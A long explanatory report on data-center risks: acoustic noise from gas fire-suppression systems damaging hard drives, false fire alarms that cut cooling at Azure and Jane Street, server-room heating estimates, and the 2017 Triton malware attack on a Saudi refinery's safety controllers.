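The thresholds can't be compared directly with a sound meter's reading during a gas release, because both test programs used noise in one narrow band of pitches at a time, while a discharge covers many bands at once. If a discharge of 120 dB spread its energy evenly over 14 bands, each band would receive about 108.5 dB, which is just below Dutta's averages but well above the thresholds of the sensitive drives. At 130 dB, the lowest figure reported for ING, each band would receive about 118.5 dB, and the average drive would lose at least half its speed in nearly every band. Real discharges are less even, and the bands may do more harm together than separately. Still,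 the estimate suggests that an increase of 10 dB can be the difference between a release that disrupts a few drives and one that stops most of them.

### Recovery and permanent damage

Siemens also exposed the same drives to real discharges of nitrogen, argon and two gas mixtures stored at 300 bar. The noise disturbed the drives, but none lost data or suffered permanent damage, which is one of the findings that do not help the company's sales.

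Other results are less reassuring. In the discharge that Fire Buyer describes, every drive in a storage unit slowed down as soon as the gas began to flow. Most gradually recovered, but two failed. *Betriebssicheres Rechenzentrum* (Schneider, 2015), a presentation by a Siemens consultant, reports that a study of standard discharge systems reproduced many logical errors, in which data is wrong or missing, and a few physical ones.

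Repeated exposure may be worse than a single loud event. Dutta noticed that some drives were slower after four or five full rounds of testing, even in quiet conditions. Others became faster, by up to 100%, and then failed permanently in the next round. Dutta calls these observations anecdotal and suggests studying a "dose" of noise, as specialists do for human hearing. Heat might also have contributed, because some drives overheated in the chamber when the air was warmer than 20–25 °C.

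Siemens' publications are inconsistent about the threshold for damage. The 2016 press release *"Quiet" Fire Extinguisher Protects Hard Disks* says that levels of 110 dB or more can damage drives. The white paper describes mostly temporary effects at that level, and its strongest warning is for levels above 140 dB. The white paper is the better guide because it explains how the company tested the drives.

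These results can be reconciled with the dozens of drives that ING reportedly lost. If a loud discharge ruins 2% of the drives in a room, a test of four drives would end without a failure about 92% of the time, while a data center with 2,000 drives would lose about 40. Some drives at ING may also have been closer to a nozzle than any drive in the laboratory. Operators may replace drives that a storage controller has marked as failed, even if those drives would have worked again after a restart. The laboratory results make permanent damage credible but do not allow a good estimate of how many drives a given release will destroy.

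### A worked example with four nozzles

An operator who wants to know whether a hall is at risk needs some decibel arithmetic. When several unrelated sources are equally loud at the drive, their energies add up. The total level of N such sources is

L(total) = L(one) + 10 log₁₀(N)

Four nozzles produce four times the sound energy of one, so the sound level is about 6 dB higher (10 log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6). The sound pressure only doubles, because energy is proportional to the square of pressure.

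Suppose one nozzle produces 114 dB at a rack of drives. Four such nozzles at the same distance produce 120 dB, the level at which Siemens expects performance to collapse. Replacing each with a nozzle that is 20 dB quieter lowers the total to 100 dB, which is a tenth of the sound pressure and a hundredth of the energy. Some drives may still slow down a little, but most should keep working.

The same arithmetic shows how much other changes can contribute. The figures for distance and reverberation come from Siemens.

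| Change | Effect on the level | Sound pressure at the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal nozzles instead of one | +6 dB | Doubles |
| Nozzles that are 20 dB quieter | −20 dB | Falls to a tenth |
| Twice the distance from the nozzle, with no reflections | −6 dB | Halves |
| Half the reverberation time | −3 dB | Falls by about 30% |

Using fewer nozzles does not usefully reduce the noise. Going from four nozzles to one would lower the sound level by 6 dB only if the remaining nozzle got no louder, but it would have to carry four times as much gas. A large hall is not necessarily louder than a small one, because although it needs more gas and more nozzles, the sound spreads through a larger space. Siemens concludes that the sound level depends mainly on the nozzles, the room's acoustics, the discharge time and the gas flow.

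### Quieter nozzles, slower discharge and other protections

A quieter nozzle is the only change in the table that can bring the noise in a hall from well above the danger level to well below it. Siemens' design lowers the pressure in two stages. The gas first expands inside the nozzle, which traps much of the noise, and then passes through a metal mesh and leaves in many small jets. Many small jets are quieter in total than a few large ones, and they shift the noise toward pitches that disturb drives less. A good design also avoids whistling. Dutta cites earlier experiments in which drives lost more performance when pure tones accompanied the hiss.

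The evidence that these nozzles protect drives is mostly indirect. Siemens and an external test institute measured the noise of its nozzle outdoors, but a full discharge over racks of working drives would be a stronger test. The false release at Nasdaq is a reason for caution, since the building's operator had advertised nozzles with silencers. Siemens says its own nozzle reduces noise at the source, unlike such add-on silencers, but it is not a neutral judge of its competitors' products.

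Buyers also need to check what a quoted figure means. In one example from Siemens, a single test of a nozzle could appear in a brochure as either 85.9 dB or 112.0 dB. The lower figure is the sound pressure two meters away, over a limited range of pitches. The higher one is the total sound power the nozzle emits over a wider range. Many suppliers also use the dB(A) scale, which gives less weight to pitches that people hear poorly. A drive's sensitivity to pitch differs from the human ear's, so Siemens considers that scale of little use for assessing the risk to drives.

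Operators can also reduce the noise by slowing the discharge. Siemens recommends extending it to 120 seconds wherever possible, which halves the average flow compared with a 60-second discharge. Siemens does not give the reduction in decibels, but Fire Buyer reports that two small nozzles, each carrying half the gas, make less noise than one large nozzle. Two equal sources together are 3 dB louder than one, so each small nozzle must be more than 3 dB quieter than the large one. Halving the flow through every nozzle in a room would probably also make the discharge more than 3 dB quieter. However, the gas would take longer to reach the concentration that puts out a fire.

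A related measure is a valve that keeps the flow constant. According to Siemens' 2013 brochure *Sinorix Silent Extinguishing Technology*, this removes the peak at the start of a discharge. The drives in Fire Buyer's test were affected most at that point, so the benefit could be larger than the average noise level would lead one to expect.

Absorbing panels reduce the sound that walls reflect, but not the sound that travels straight from a nozzle to a drive. Reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, is typically about 2 seconds in a room of bare concrete or glass and half a second in an office. If panels could make a bare hall as absorbent as an office, they would cut the reverberation time to a quarter and lower the sound level by about 6 dB.

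Acoustic panels and covers must not block cooling air. Fire Buyer advises that only the equipment manufacturer add acoustic covers to racks, because they can restrict airflow and overheat the electronics. The security company Sophos says foam around a single drive has the same drawback. Panels on the walls and ceiling are safer.

Moving the drives helps most if they stand in the direct path of a jet. Siemens found that the noise one meter from a standard nozzle, in line with the flow, exceeded the meters' 150 dB limit. It recommends keeping drives at least two meters from nozzles with small openings, three meters from those with large ones, and 1.5 meters from its own quiet nozzle. Beyond these distances, moving the drives farther away reduces the noise less than the table suggests, because reflected sound fills the room. In an existing hall, turning the nozzles away from the storage racks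 is probably easier than moving the racks.

In *Acoustic Nozzles to Mitigate Risk in Data Centers*, Sandahl offers a way to choose among these measures. Sandahl is a product manager at Johnson Controls and oversaw Tyco's support for the Michigan study. The operator first calculates how loud a discharge would be at the drives, accounting for how the room absorbs sound, and then compares the result with a curve showing how noise affects those drives. If the level is too high, the operator changes the nozzles, the materials or the position of the drives. This is good advice, but it depends on data that may be hard to obtain. Siemens points out that drive makers do not include noise sensitivity in their specifications.

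Sirens are as much a concern as nozzles. Schneider lists a pneumatic horn at 110–120 dB, and Fire Buyer reports that some pneumatic sirens have slowed drives. The siren sounds before the gas flows, so it can disturb drives even if someone stops the release in time. Replacing a pneumatic siren with an electronic one removes that risk cheaply.

The surest protection is to stop the drives before the gas arrives. Fire Buyer says that shutting down storage during the warning period avoids data loss and damage entirely. However, Siemens allows at most 30 seconds after the second smoke detector responds, and recommends using them for a "panic dump", in which the storage system quickly saves the data still in its memory. It considers the first detector's alarm the ideal moment to hand operations over to a backup site. Automating either step would turn some false alarms into outages, even when no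 gas escapes. A bank or an exchange with a well-tested backup may find that acceptable.

### Experiments with deliberate sound

Security researchers have used loudspeakers, not gas systems, to test whether an attacker could cause the same faults on purpose. Their experiments show how drives and computers respond to the sound, but provide no evidence that anyone could trigger a gas release.

Bolton and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and Zhejiang University, tested drives from three manufacturers and simulated what happened inside them. In one drive, writing slowed at 115.3 dB and stopped at 117.2 dB, which is about 25% more sound pressure. This matches the steep decline that Dutta saw. Bolton's team also found a separate fault, in which some sounds falsely trigger the shock sensor that parks the head safely if someone drops the machine. With this fault, the drive either works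 normally or stops altogether.

Windows and Linux sometimes timed out waiting for the drive and could not communicate with it again even after the sound stopped. The experiments also suggested that sound may cause significant numbers of bad sectors, areas of the disk that can no longer hold data reliably. In case studies, the researchers used sound to crash a laptop and stop a surveillance system from recording video.

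Bolton and colleagues proposed three defenses. A new controller, which a manufacturer could install as a software update, would correct the head's position more effectively and keep it within its limits. In simulations, a drive with this controller worked normally during an attack. Comparing the readings of several sensors could reveal a false shock signal, and damping materials could weaken the sound before it reaches the drive. The controller would also help against gas releases if it could correct for noise at many pitches at once.

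Shahrad, Mosenia and colleagues at Princeton and Purdue independently reached a similar conclusion in *Acoustic Denial of Service Attacks on Hard Disk Drives* (2018). They examined the physical characteristics of several drives, then used sound to vibrate the platters until reading and writing failed. They demonstrated the attack on personal computers and surveillance equipment. Neither study tested a data center's storage system, with its cabinets and redundant drives.

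In *AquaSonic*, Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied underwater data centers, which a few companies have built to use the sea for cooling. They put a rack server with a redundant array of drives in a metal enclosure, submerged it in a laboratory tank and later in a lake, and exposed it to sound from an underwater loudspeaker. The array lost between 17% and 100% of its throughput. In the lake, it lost 61% with the loudspeaker about six meters away, the greatest distance the dock allowed.

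Redundancy did not protect the array because the sound reached all of its drives at once. A distributed file system also stopped providing data after 2.4 minutes, and a program that distributes work among servers sent up to 74% of it to one machine. According to the University of Florida's *Aquasonic*, some drives were permanently destroyed within minutes. Decibel figures from these underwater tests cannot be applied directly to an ordinary data hall, because the same sound source gives a reading about 60 dB higher in water than in air.

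Sheldon and colleagues considered several defenses. Soundproof panels made the servers too hot, and the University of Florida reports that active noise cancellation was too cumbersome and expensive. The team preferred software that checks whether neighboring drives slow down at the same moment. On the researchers' own data, the software detected 98.2% of attacks with no false alarms. The result is promising, but it comes from a single type of workload, and drives in a busy data center can slow down together for many harmless reasons.

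Detection also has to be fast. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) reports that a whole system may fail within about 85 seconds, while automatic recovery can take up to 15 minutes to begin. An inert gas discharge lasts only one or two minutes, so software that waits for drives to slow down would have little time to help. The releasing panel can give an earlier warning because its countdown starts before the discharge.

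### Newer drives and solid-state storage

The drives in these tests are aging. The largest drive Dutta tested held 10 terabytes, and Siemens last ran tests in 2021. Recent work on hostile sound has mostly addressed other questions. The 2025 study and *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026) are about locating a source of sound near an underwater or offshore data center.

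It is hard to predict how loud sound would affect a current high-capacity drive. Closer tracks leave the head less room for error, but Siemens notes that drives for professional storage now withstand more vibration than desktop models, and that some have sensors that measure vibration and compensate for it. Many also stop retrying a failed read quickly so that the array can fetch the data from another drive, though this doesn't help if the noise has disturbed all of them. Siemens found little change in sensitivity between 2009 and 2021, which suggests that these trends had roughly canceled out by then. It still advises operators to check each new generation of drives.

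Solid-state drives store data in memory chips and have no head or platter for noise to disturb. Siemens, which sells quieter nozzles, accepts that these drives can solve the problem. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* calls them "theoretically" not susceptible. Disk drives remain in use mainly because they are cheaper for the amount of data they hold. Sheldon and colleagues put the price of a terabyte at about $35 on disk and $60–80 on solid-state storage.

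Many data centers therefore put a small, fast solid-state cache in front of a large store of disks. Sheldon and colleagues found that the cache was almost immune to sound, but the system still slowed down. With every cache size they tried, write times rose from between 1 and 200 milliseconds to between 200 and 800 milliseconds during the attack. A cache can absorb a short interruption, but once it is full the system has to wait for the disks. The largest cache they tested was only 2 gigabytes, and a bigger one might have delayed the slowdown.

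## False fire alarms that stopped cooling or threatened to release water

Solid-state drives can withstand the noise of a gas release, but they still need cooling. A fire alarm can endanger them even when nothing is discharged, by triggering an interlock that stops the fans while the servers keep running and giving off heat. In a room with pre-action sprinklers, the same alarm may also fill the overhead pipes with water.

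### The Azure outage of September 2017

Microsoft runs the North Europe region of its Azure cloud service from data centers in Dublin (Sverdlik, 2017, *Microsoft Says Azure Outage Caused by Accidental Fire-Suppression Gas Release*). On 29 September 2017, the fire suppression system in one of them unexpectedly released inert gas during routine maintenance. The release automatically stopped the air handlers, which cool the air and blow it through the hall. Microsoft wrote in its incident report, quoted by DCD, that they stopped "as designed for containment and safety".

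While staff checked the conditions and restarted the air handlers, parts of the affected zone became too hot. Some machines shut down or rebooted automatically to avoid overheating. Within 35 minutes, all the air handlers were running and the temperature was back to normal.

The outage lasted much longer, six hours and 48 minutes, from 13:27 to 20:15 UTC. Some servers and storage systems had shut down uncontrollably, and engineers needed several more hours to find the faults and recover the equipment. Sverdlik reports that 13 Azure services, including virtual machines and backup, depended on the affected storage. Some slowed down and others became unavailable. Microsoft said that customers who had spread their virtual machines across separate groups of hardware would not have noticed.

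Microsoft attributed the automatic shutdowns in this outage to heat and the uncontrolled ones to uneven temperatures. Its report mentions neither noise nor destroyed hardware, so it does not support Gizmodo's grouping of the outage with the noise damage at ING and Nasdaq. Heat is enough to explain everything Microsoft described, but noise could still have played some part, since inert gas is the louder type and storage was slow to recover. The exact time of the release would help settle the question, because noise disturbs a drive within seconds and heat takes minutes, but the press accounts don't give it.

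Microsoft described the trigger as a release of gas during maintenance and did not mention a false smoke signal, although Darrow (2017), in *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft's Azure Cloud*, calls it an "errant fire alarm". The company said it would examine its maintenance of the system to find out why the gas escaped.

### Jane Street's machine room

A false smoke alarm stopped the cooling at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, according to *How a false smoke alarm almost drowned Jane Street's only NYC datacenter* (Bacarella, 2026). Bacarella worked on the firm's systems team at the time. The firm kept about 100 server cabinets on the 33rd floor of an office tower, next to its trading floor, partly so that staff could run in and pull the power cables if an automated trading system went out of control.

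One evening, dust from contractors cutting in an adjoining room set off the smoke alarm. The alarm caused the pre-action sprinkler pipes to fill with water. It also shut down the server room's air conditioners, because moving air can feed a fire. There was no fire, but the servers were heating the room toward the temperature at which the sprinkler heads would open, about 150 °F (66 °C) according to Bacarella.

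Staff in Hong Kong noticed the problem by luck, when someone saw temperature readings rising on one server after another. They called Bacarella, who lived nine minutes' walk away. He ran back and pulled out the power cords in every cabinet. He then watched the thermometer climb from 141 °F to 143.6 °F (62 °C) and stop, less than 4 °C below the danger point. The continued rise after the power was off is physically plausible because hot metal keeps warming the air for a while. The New York markets had closed for the day, and the firm was running again the next morning.

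This is one participant's recollection, told as a "war story". Bacarella gives no date but places the event before Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, so he was writing at least 14 years later. His order of events is more reliable than a temperature remembered to a tenth of a degree. He also doesn't say where the thermometer was. Hot air rises, so the sprinkler heads on the ceiling may have been closer to opening than the reading suggests.

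Jane Street's own podcast gives some support. In Signals and Threads' *The Thermodynamics of Trading* (2025), Daniel Pontecorvo, who runs the firm's physical engineering team, recalls a cooling failure that made a data center hot enough to open sprinkler heads. No water came out because the pipes were empty. The firm then switched to heads that open at a higher temperature, which presumably respond a little more slowly to a real fire. This event seems to be different from the one Bacarella describes, in which the pipes were full and the heads stayed shut.

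The two events show a weakness in pre-action sprinklers, which release water only if an alarm fills the pipes and heat opens the sprinkler heads. A false alarm is supposed to fill the pipes without releasing water. But if the alarm also stops the cooling, the two safeguards are no longer independent, because heat from the servers can eventually open the heads unless the servers switch off or someone restores the cooling in time.

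After the false alarm, Jane Street kept its sprinklers and tightened its procedures and monitoring. At the time, individual servers did not raise an alert for running slightly hot, because that happened from time to time. The firm has since written its own software to combine readings from its buildings' cooling, power and other systems. Pontecorvo describes another incident, in which the software raised an alert at 3:58 p.m. on a trading day after someone set valves wrongly during maintenance and drained thousands of gallons of chilled water from the cooling system. Sensors at the racks can show such a problem sooner than sensors at the cooling plant.

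### How fast a hall heats up

Nearly all the electricity that servers consume becomes heat. If the fans stop and the air alone absorbs that heat, the temperature rises at

rate = P / (m × c)

where P is the power of the equipment, m is the mass of air in the room and c is the specific heat of air, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C. A hall of 1,000 cubic meters holds about 1,200 kilograms of air, and c is about 1,005 joules. With 500 kW of equipment, the rate is

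500,000 / (1,200 × 1,005) ≈ 0.41 °C per second

or about 25 °C a minute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a server with a safety threshold of 45 °C for the air entering it. If the hall started at 25 °C, it would reach that threshold in about 48 seconds.

Real rooms warm more slowly because the walls, floor and servers also absorb heat, as Lin, Zhang and VanGilder explain in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. Even a hot server absorbs some heat, because as the air entering it gets warmer, the air carries away less of the heat the server produces, and the rest goes into its chassis and circuit boards.

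The metal in the racks makes the hall warm much more slowly. In one of the paper's examples, an average rack draws 4 kW and weighs 545 kilograms. At that density, a 500 kW load would come from 125 racks weighing about 68 metric tons in total. If a kilogram of rack takes about 500 joules to warm by 1 °C, which is typical of steel, the racks can absorb 28 times as much heat as the air for the same temperature rise. If the air and racks warmed at the same rate, the temperature would rise by about 0.9 °C a minute, and the hall would take around 24 minutes to reach 45 °C.

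The true rate lies between these two figures and falls with time, because the air heats up before the metal does. Lin and colleagues modeled a small, densely filled room after a loss of cooling and found that its average air temperature rose from 28.4 °C to 32.5 °C in the first 30 seconds, to 34.7 °C after a minute and to 37.3 °C after five minutes. They say the initial rate could easily be 5 °C a minute or more.

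The same reasoning makes Bacarella's story plausible. If the room began at about 22 °C and heated for 20 to 40 minutes before he finished, it warmed by 1–2 °C a minute on average. He doesn't give the equipment's power or the elapsed time, so this is only a rough check.

An average temperature also hides the hottest spots, as Microsoft's uneven temperatures in Dublin suggest. Alissa, Nemati and colleagues (2016), in *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers*, cut the cooling airflow in a real facility with working servers and compared open aisles with contained ones, where panels separate the cold supply air from the hot exhaust. Sensors outside the servers indicated that containment gave the operator more time, but sensors inside showed the opposite. Processors got hotter in the contained aisle because the panels obstructed the airflow after the cooling failed.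 An operator who relies on room thermometers may have much less time than the readings suggest.

Most preparations for a loss of cooling assume a power cut. Lin and colleagues recommend backup power for fans and pumps, chillers that restart quickly, and tanks of chilled water. These measures do little when a fire interlock keeps the fans off even though power is available, because an air-cooled hall needs fans to blow air across the cold water coils. However, the chillers may keep running during a false alarm, whereas a standard chiller that has lost power typically needs 10–15 minutes to restart. If they do keep running, cold air can return soon after staff restart the fans, so how hot the hall gets depends largely on how long staff take to confirm that there is no fire.

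During that interval, servers that shut down automatically protect their own chips and stop heating the room, which gives the remaining machines more time. In a hall with filled sprinkler pipes, enough shutdowns could also keep the sprinkler heads from opening. At Jane Street, automatic shutdowns were apparently not enough to do this without Bacarella's help, because too much equipment was still running at around 60 °C.

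### How liquid cooling changes the estimate

Liquid cooling carries heat away from the chips through pipes, so some cooling continues when the fans stop. If liquid removed 80% of the heat in the 500 kW hall and the pumps kept running, only 100 kW would go into the air. The air-only estimate of the temperature rise would then fall from 25 °C to 5 °C a minute. A false alarm that stops only the air handlers is therefore less dangerous to equipment in such a hall, although memory, power supplies and other parts that still depend on air could overheat.

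If the interlocks or an emergency power-off also stop the pumps while the chips stay on, there is much less time to act. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the heating formula to a 25-kilogram computing module that draws 5 kW and has lost its cooling. The hardware warms by about 0.4 °C a second and uses up a 25 °C safety margin in roughly a minute. The paper concludes that the power must go off within a few seconds, and that moving the work to other machines takes too long to save the chips. The paper is about data centers in space, but a liquid-cooled module on the ground is in a similar position because it has little surface designed to shed heat into the air.

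Engineers who work on ordinary data centers give similar warnings. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says dense AI systems can reach critical temperatures within seconds after cooling fails. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, describes the engineering consultancy Cundall's computer models of a power failure. In one scenario, with no backup power for the cooling equipment and no stored chilled water, temperatures exceeded industry limits within seconds. Backup power for the pumps and fans helped somewhat. A large enough tank of chilled water helped most, and kept the water reaching the liquid cooling units within limits throughout the failure. Both companies sell products or services that address the problem, but Cundall checked its model against a live test in October 2025, and the two agreed to within 0.2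 °C.

Higher power density is part of the reason. Pontecorvo says that 10–15 kW was high for a rack ten years ago, while Jane Street now has designs for 170 kW. Three such racks draw as much power as the 125 in the example above, with a small fraction of the metal to absorb the heat. Water can carry 3,000–4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, which makes such racks possible. But the chips then depend on a continuous flow of water, and Uptime Institute (2026) notes that one cooling failure can affect several servers at once.

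### Overheating, sudden power loss and water compared

Overheating is usually reversible if the servers shut down in time. The Dublin outage lasted most of a working day, but Microsoft reported no hardware losses. On 5 November 2025, overheating at an Azure data center in the Netherlands region triggered automatic shutdowns to protect the hardware, according to w.media's *'Thermal Event' at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* (2025). Storage units in part of the region went offline, and the Dutch national rail operator reported delays.

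Automatic shutdown can also come too late. In September 2018, voltage swells caused by lightning shut down the cooling at an Azure data center in Texas. A reserve of cooling kept the temperature down at first. Once it ran out, parts of the building heated so quickly that "some hardware was damaged before it could shut down", according to the Microsoft analysis that DCD quotes. The damaged hardware included a significant number of storage servers. No fire alarm was involved, but a false alarm might stop the fans and chillers in the same way. Microsoft (2018) acknowledged that the resulting outage was the longest in seven years for users of its software development service.

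Equipment that survives half an hour of overheating has probably lost little of its working life. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* cites industry figures in which servers fail 1.61 times as often at 37.5 °C as at 20 °C. By that measure, an hour at 37.5 °C adds about as much wear as 37 extra minutes of normal running. The figures describe steady operation, so they are of little use for estimating the effect of a brief rise to 60 °C.

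A sudden loss of power normally spares the hardware too, but it gives programs no time to save their work. Recovery can take longer than after overheating because everything stops at once. In February 2026, an unexpected power interruption at one data center disrupted Azure's West US region for about 20 hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). At the University of California, Berkeley, a burning server set off both the fire suppression and the emergency power-off on a Friday in September 2015 (Kuroda, *Catch Fire and Halt*, 2016). Nearly all the online services hosted on campus went down, and the recovery lasted through the weekend. A long AI training run mainly loses the work done since its last checkpoint, which Pontecorvo says could be a day or more.

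Water does the most lasting damage. Uptime Institute recommends sprinklers but states that they destroy sensitive equipment when they discharge. Insurers and local authorities generally accept this because they consider servers replaceable and give priority to the building and its occupants. Cutting the power first improves the chance of drying and reusing some of the equipment. Bacarella pulled the cords to spare the machines from water. This subjected every machine in the room to a sudden power loss, but it was clearly the right choice.

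Uptime Institute also argues for sprinklers because a fire opens only the heads nearest to it, which keeps the damage local. The damage may not stay local after a false alarm that stops the cooling. The whole ceiling warms up, so many heads could open within a short time and soak racks across the room. Such a discharge is probably rare, because it requires filled pipes, stopped fans and servers that keep running until the heads open. No equipment got wet in either of the Jane Street events.

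## The 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi plant's safety controllers

The gas releases and false alarms at ING, Nasdaq, Microsoft and Jane Street all appear to have been accidents. In 2017, however, intruders installed malware on the controllers of the safety instrumented system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controllers shut down the refinery in June and again in August, and nobody found the intruders until after the second shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which compiles the public evidence, concludes that the attack caused no physical damage.

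The malware has three names because three organizations published analyses of it. The security company FireEye called it Triton, its competitor Dragos called it Trisis, and the US government called it HatMan. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written at the US research organization MITRE, describes it as the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system.

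Jeffries and colleagues also note that no company has identified itself as the victim. The name Petro Rabigh comes mainly from E&E News, an energy news service, which based its 2019 account on nonpublic documents and many anonymous interviews. A later US indictment does not name the refinery, but according to Hart Energy, the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory accepts the identification, and nothing in the official accounts contradicts it.

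### What the controllers protected

Petro Rabigh is a joint venture between the oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. It covers 3,000 acres and makes more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year. Its safety controllers are from Schneider Electric's Triconex line.

The intruders reached controllers that protected sulfur recovery and burner management, among other processes, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Sulfur recovery treats hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas that refining produces. Burner management cuts off the fuel to a furnace if the flame goes out, so that unburned fuel can't collect and explode. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped investigate the attack, said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulfide or an explosion. E&E News compares the danger to the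 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people.

A Triconex controller contains three main processors. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), all three run the same program and vote on its outputs in every cycle. If an electrical disturbance causes one processor to signal that a valve must close when the vessel's pressure is normal, the other two outvote it, the valve stays open, and the controller takes the faulty processor out of service. A single faulty processor therefore does not stop the plant or prevent a necessary shutdown.

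The output cards, which pass the controller's commands to valves and switches, provide another safeguard. Engineers can usually configure them to go to a safe state if all the processors fail, and sometimes also if the controller loses power. For a furnace, the safe state is normally a closed fuel valve.

Voting works only while the processors can communicate and stay synchronized. Reliabilityweb, a site for maintenance engineers, describes a gas turbine that shut down automatically after only one of three controllers failed. Such a system stops the process when its vote is no longer reliable, because its designers preferred an unnecessary shutdown to running the plant unprotected.

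Like voting among sensors, voting among processors protects only against independent faults. If an engineer's error or an intruder's change reaches all three copies of the program, the processors can all produce the same wrong output.

### The intrusion and the two shutdowns

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. Jeffries and colleagues report that Mandiant, FireEye's investigation business, found they had been there for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Accounts differ on how they got in. E&E News blames a poorly configured firewall, the US Treasury blames phishing (deceptive messages), and the indictment gives no explanation.

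The intruders moved from the office network into the plant's operational technology. According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, they used stolen credentials and a server holding the plant's historical data to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Idaho National Laboratory dates this step to about 29 May.

Within days, the attackers installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and minutes later the controller started an emergency shutdown. The laboratory dates the shutdown to 2 June, a Friday, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, says it happened on a Saturday evening, when only a skeleton crew was at work. The outage lasted about a week.

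Petro Rabigh called in Schneider Electric, whose specialists ran tests on site, took the controller back to their laboratory, and found nothing very unusual. According to CyberScoop, the inquiry covered mechanical and engineering causes but not cybersecurity. It concluded that there had been a malfunction, and the plant restarted. Gutmanis later called this "a missed opportunity" to find the attackers and prevent the August outage. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) attributes the misdiagnosis to Schneider Electric.

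The mistake is understandable, because controllers fail for ordinary reasons much more often than through sabotage, and nobody had publicly reported malware on a safety controller before. But the controller had stopped a refinery while the process seemed to be working normally, which was a reason to check whether someone had changed its program as well as whether its hardware was faulty.

Over the next two months, the intruders stole more credentials and installed an updated version of Triton on another controller. It spread to more controllers within hours, according to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped. Engineers in the control room had seen nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant.

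Reports differ on how much equipment was involved in August. E&E News says two shutdown systems tripped and at least six controllers contained the malware. Idaho National Laboratory says all six controllers started a safety shutdown. The "two emergency shutdowns" in US government statements are the June and August outages, not the two systems that tripped in August.

### The investigation

After the second shutdown, engineers searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which the company normally kept apart. Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of Petro Rabigh, sent a team that included Gutmanis. He recalled a "state of panic" at the plant, where at first no one could rule out an insider. The team soon found Triton and a lot of other malware of unknown origin.

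The investigators also worried that the intruders had left hidden code that would activate once they lost their connection. There is no report of any such code, but the intruders resisted removal. In mid-August, they deleted traces of Triton from engineering workstations. When the company changed its passwords and added login codes sent by text message, the intruders altered the phone numbers on file to capture the codes. Some weeks later, they broke into a file server to look for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

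Petro Rabigh announced on 14 August, ten days after the trip, that it had resolved the outage. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems far too low. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or over $1 million an hour, so the estimate is less than one hour of sales. Either only a small part of the complex stopped, or the estimate omits most of the loss. The laboratory describes a complete shutdown, while E&E News says part of the complex went offline.

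### Public reports, sanctions and an indictment

Aramco's specialists could not find every infection or remove the intruders, so they urged Petro Rabigh to bring in outside help. Petro Rabigh hired FireEye. Dragos found the malware separately in mid-November and alerted its customers and the US government. Dragos has a policy of never being the first to publicize an industrial threat, so it held back its report until the information was becoming public.

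FireEye published its findings on 14 December 2017 without naming the plant or a culprit, but wrote that the activity was "consistent with a nation state preparing for an attack". ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, published its analysis, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), on 18 December.

Iran was an early suspect. A hacking group that security companies link to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks, and suspected Iranian hackers had wiped tens of thousands of Aramco's computers in 2012. But Iranian groups had little record of breaking into complicated industrial control networks, and FireEye's investigation began to point to Russia.

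In October 2018, FireEye said with "high confidence" that the intrusion was linked to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute in Moscow. Its evidence included that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton, and that the group's activity was connected to a particular person there. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific evidence of whether the institute had built the malware, and inferred only that the institute probably had the expertise to do so.

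The US government went further and imposed sanctions on the institute on 23 October 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War*, a 2022 announcement of further sanctions, states outright that the institute developed Triton but gives no evidence.

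On 24 March 2022, prosecutors unsealed a June 2021 indictment against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists three counts: conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two each carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and unsuccessfully tried to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The department notes that an indictment is an allegation. The Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders later in March 2022.

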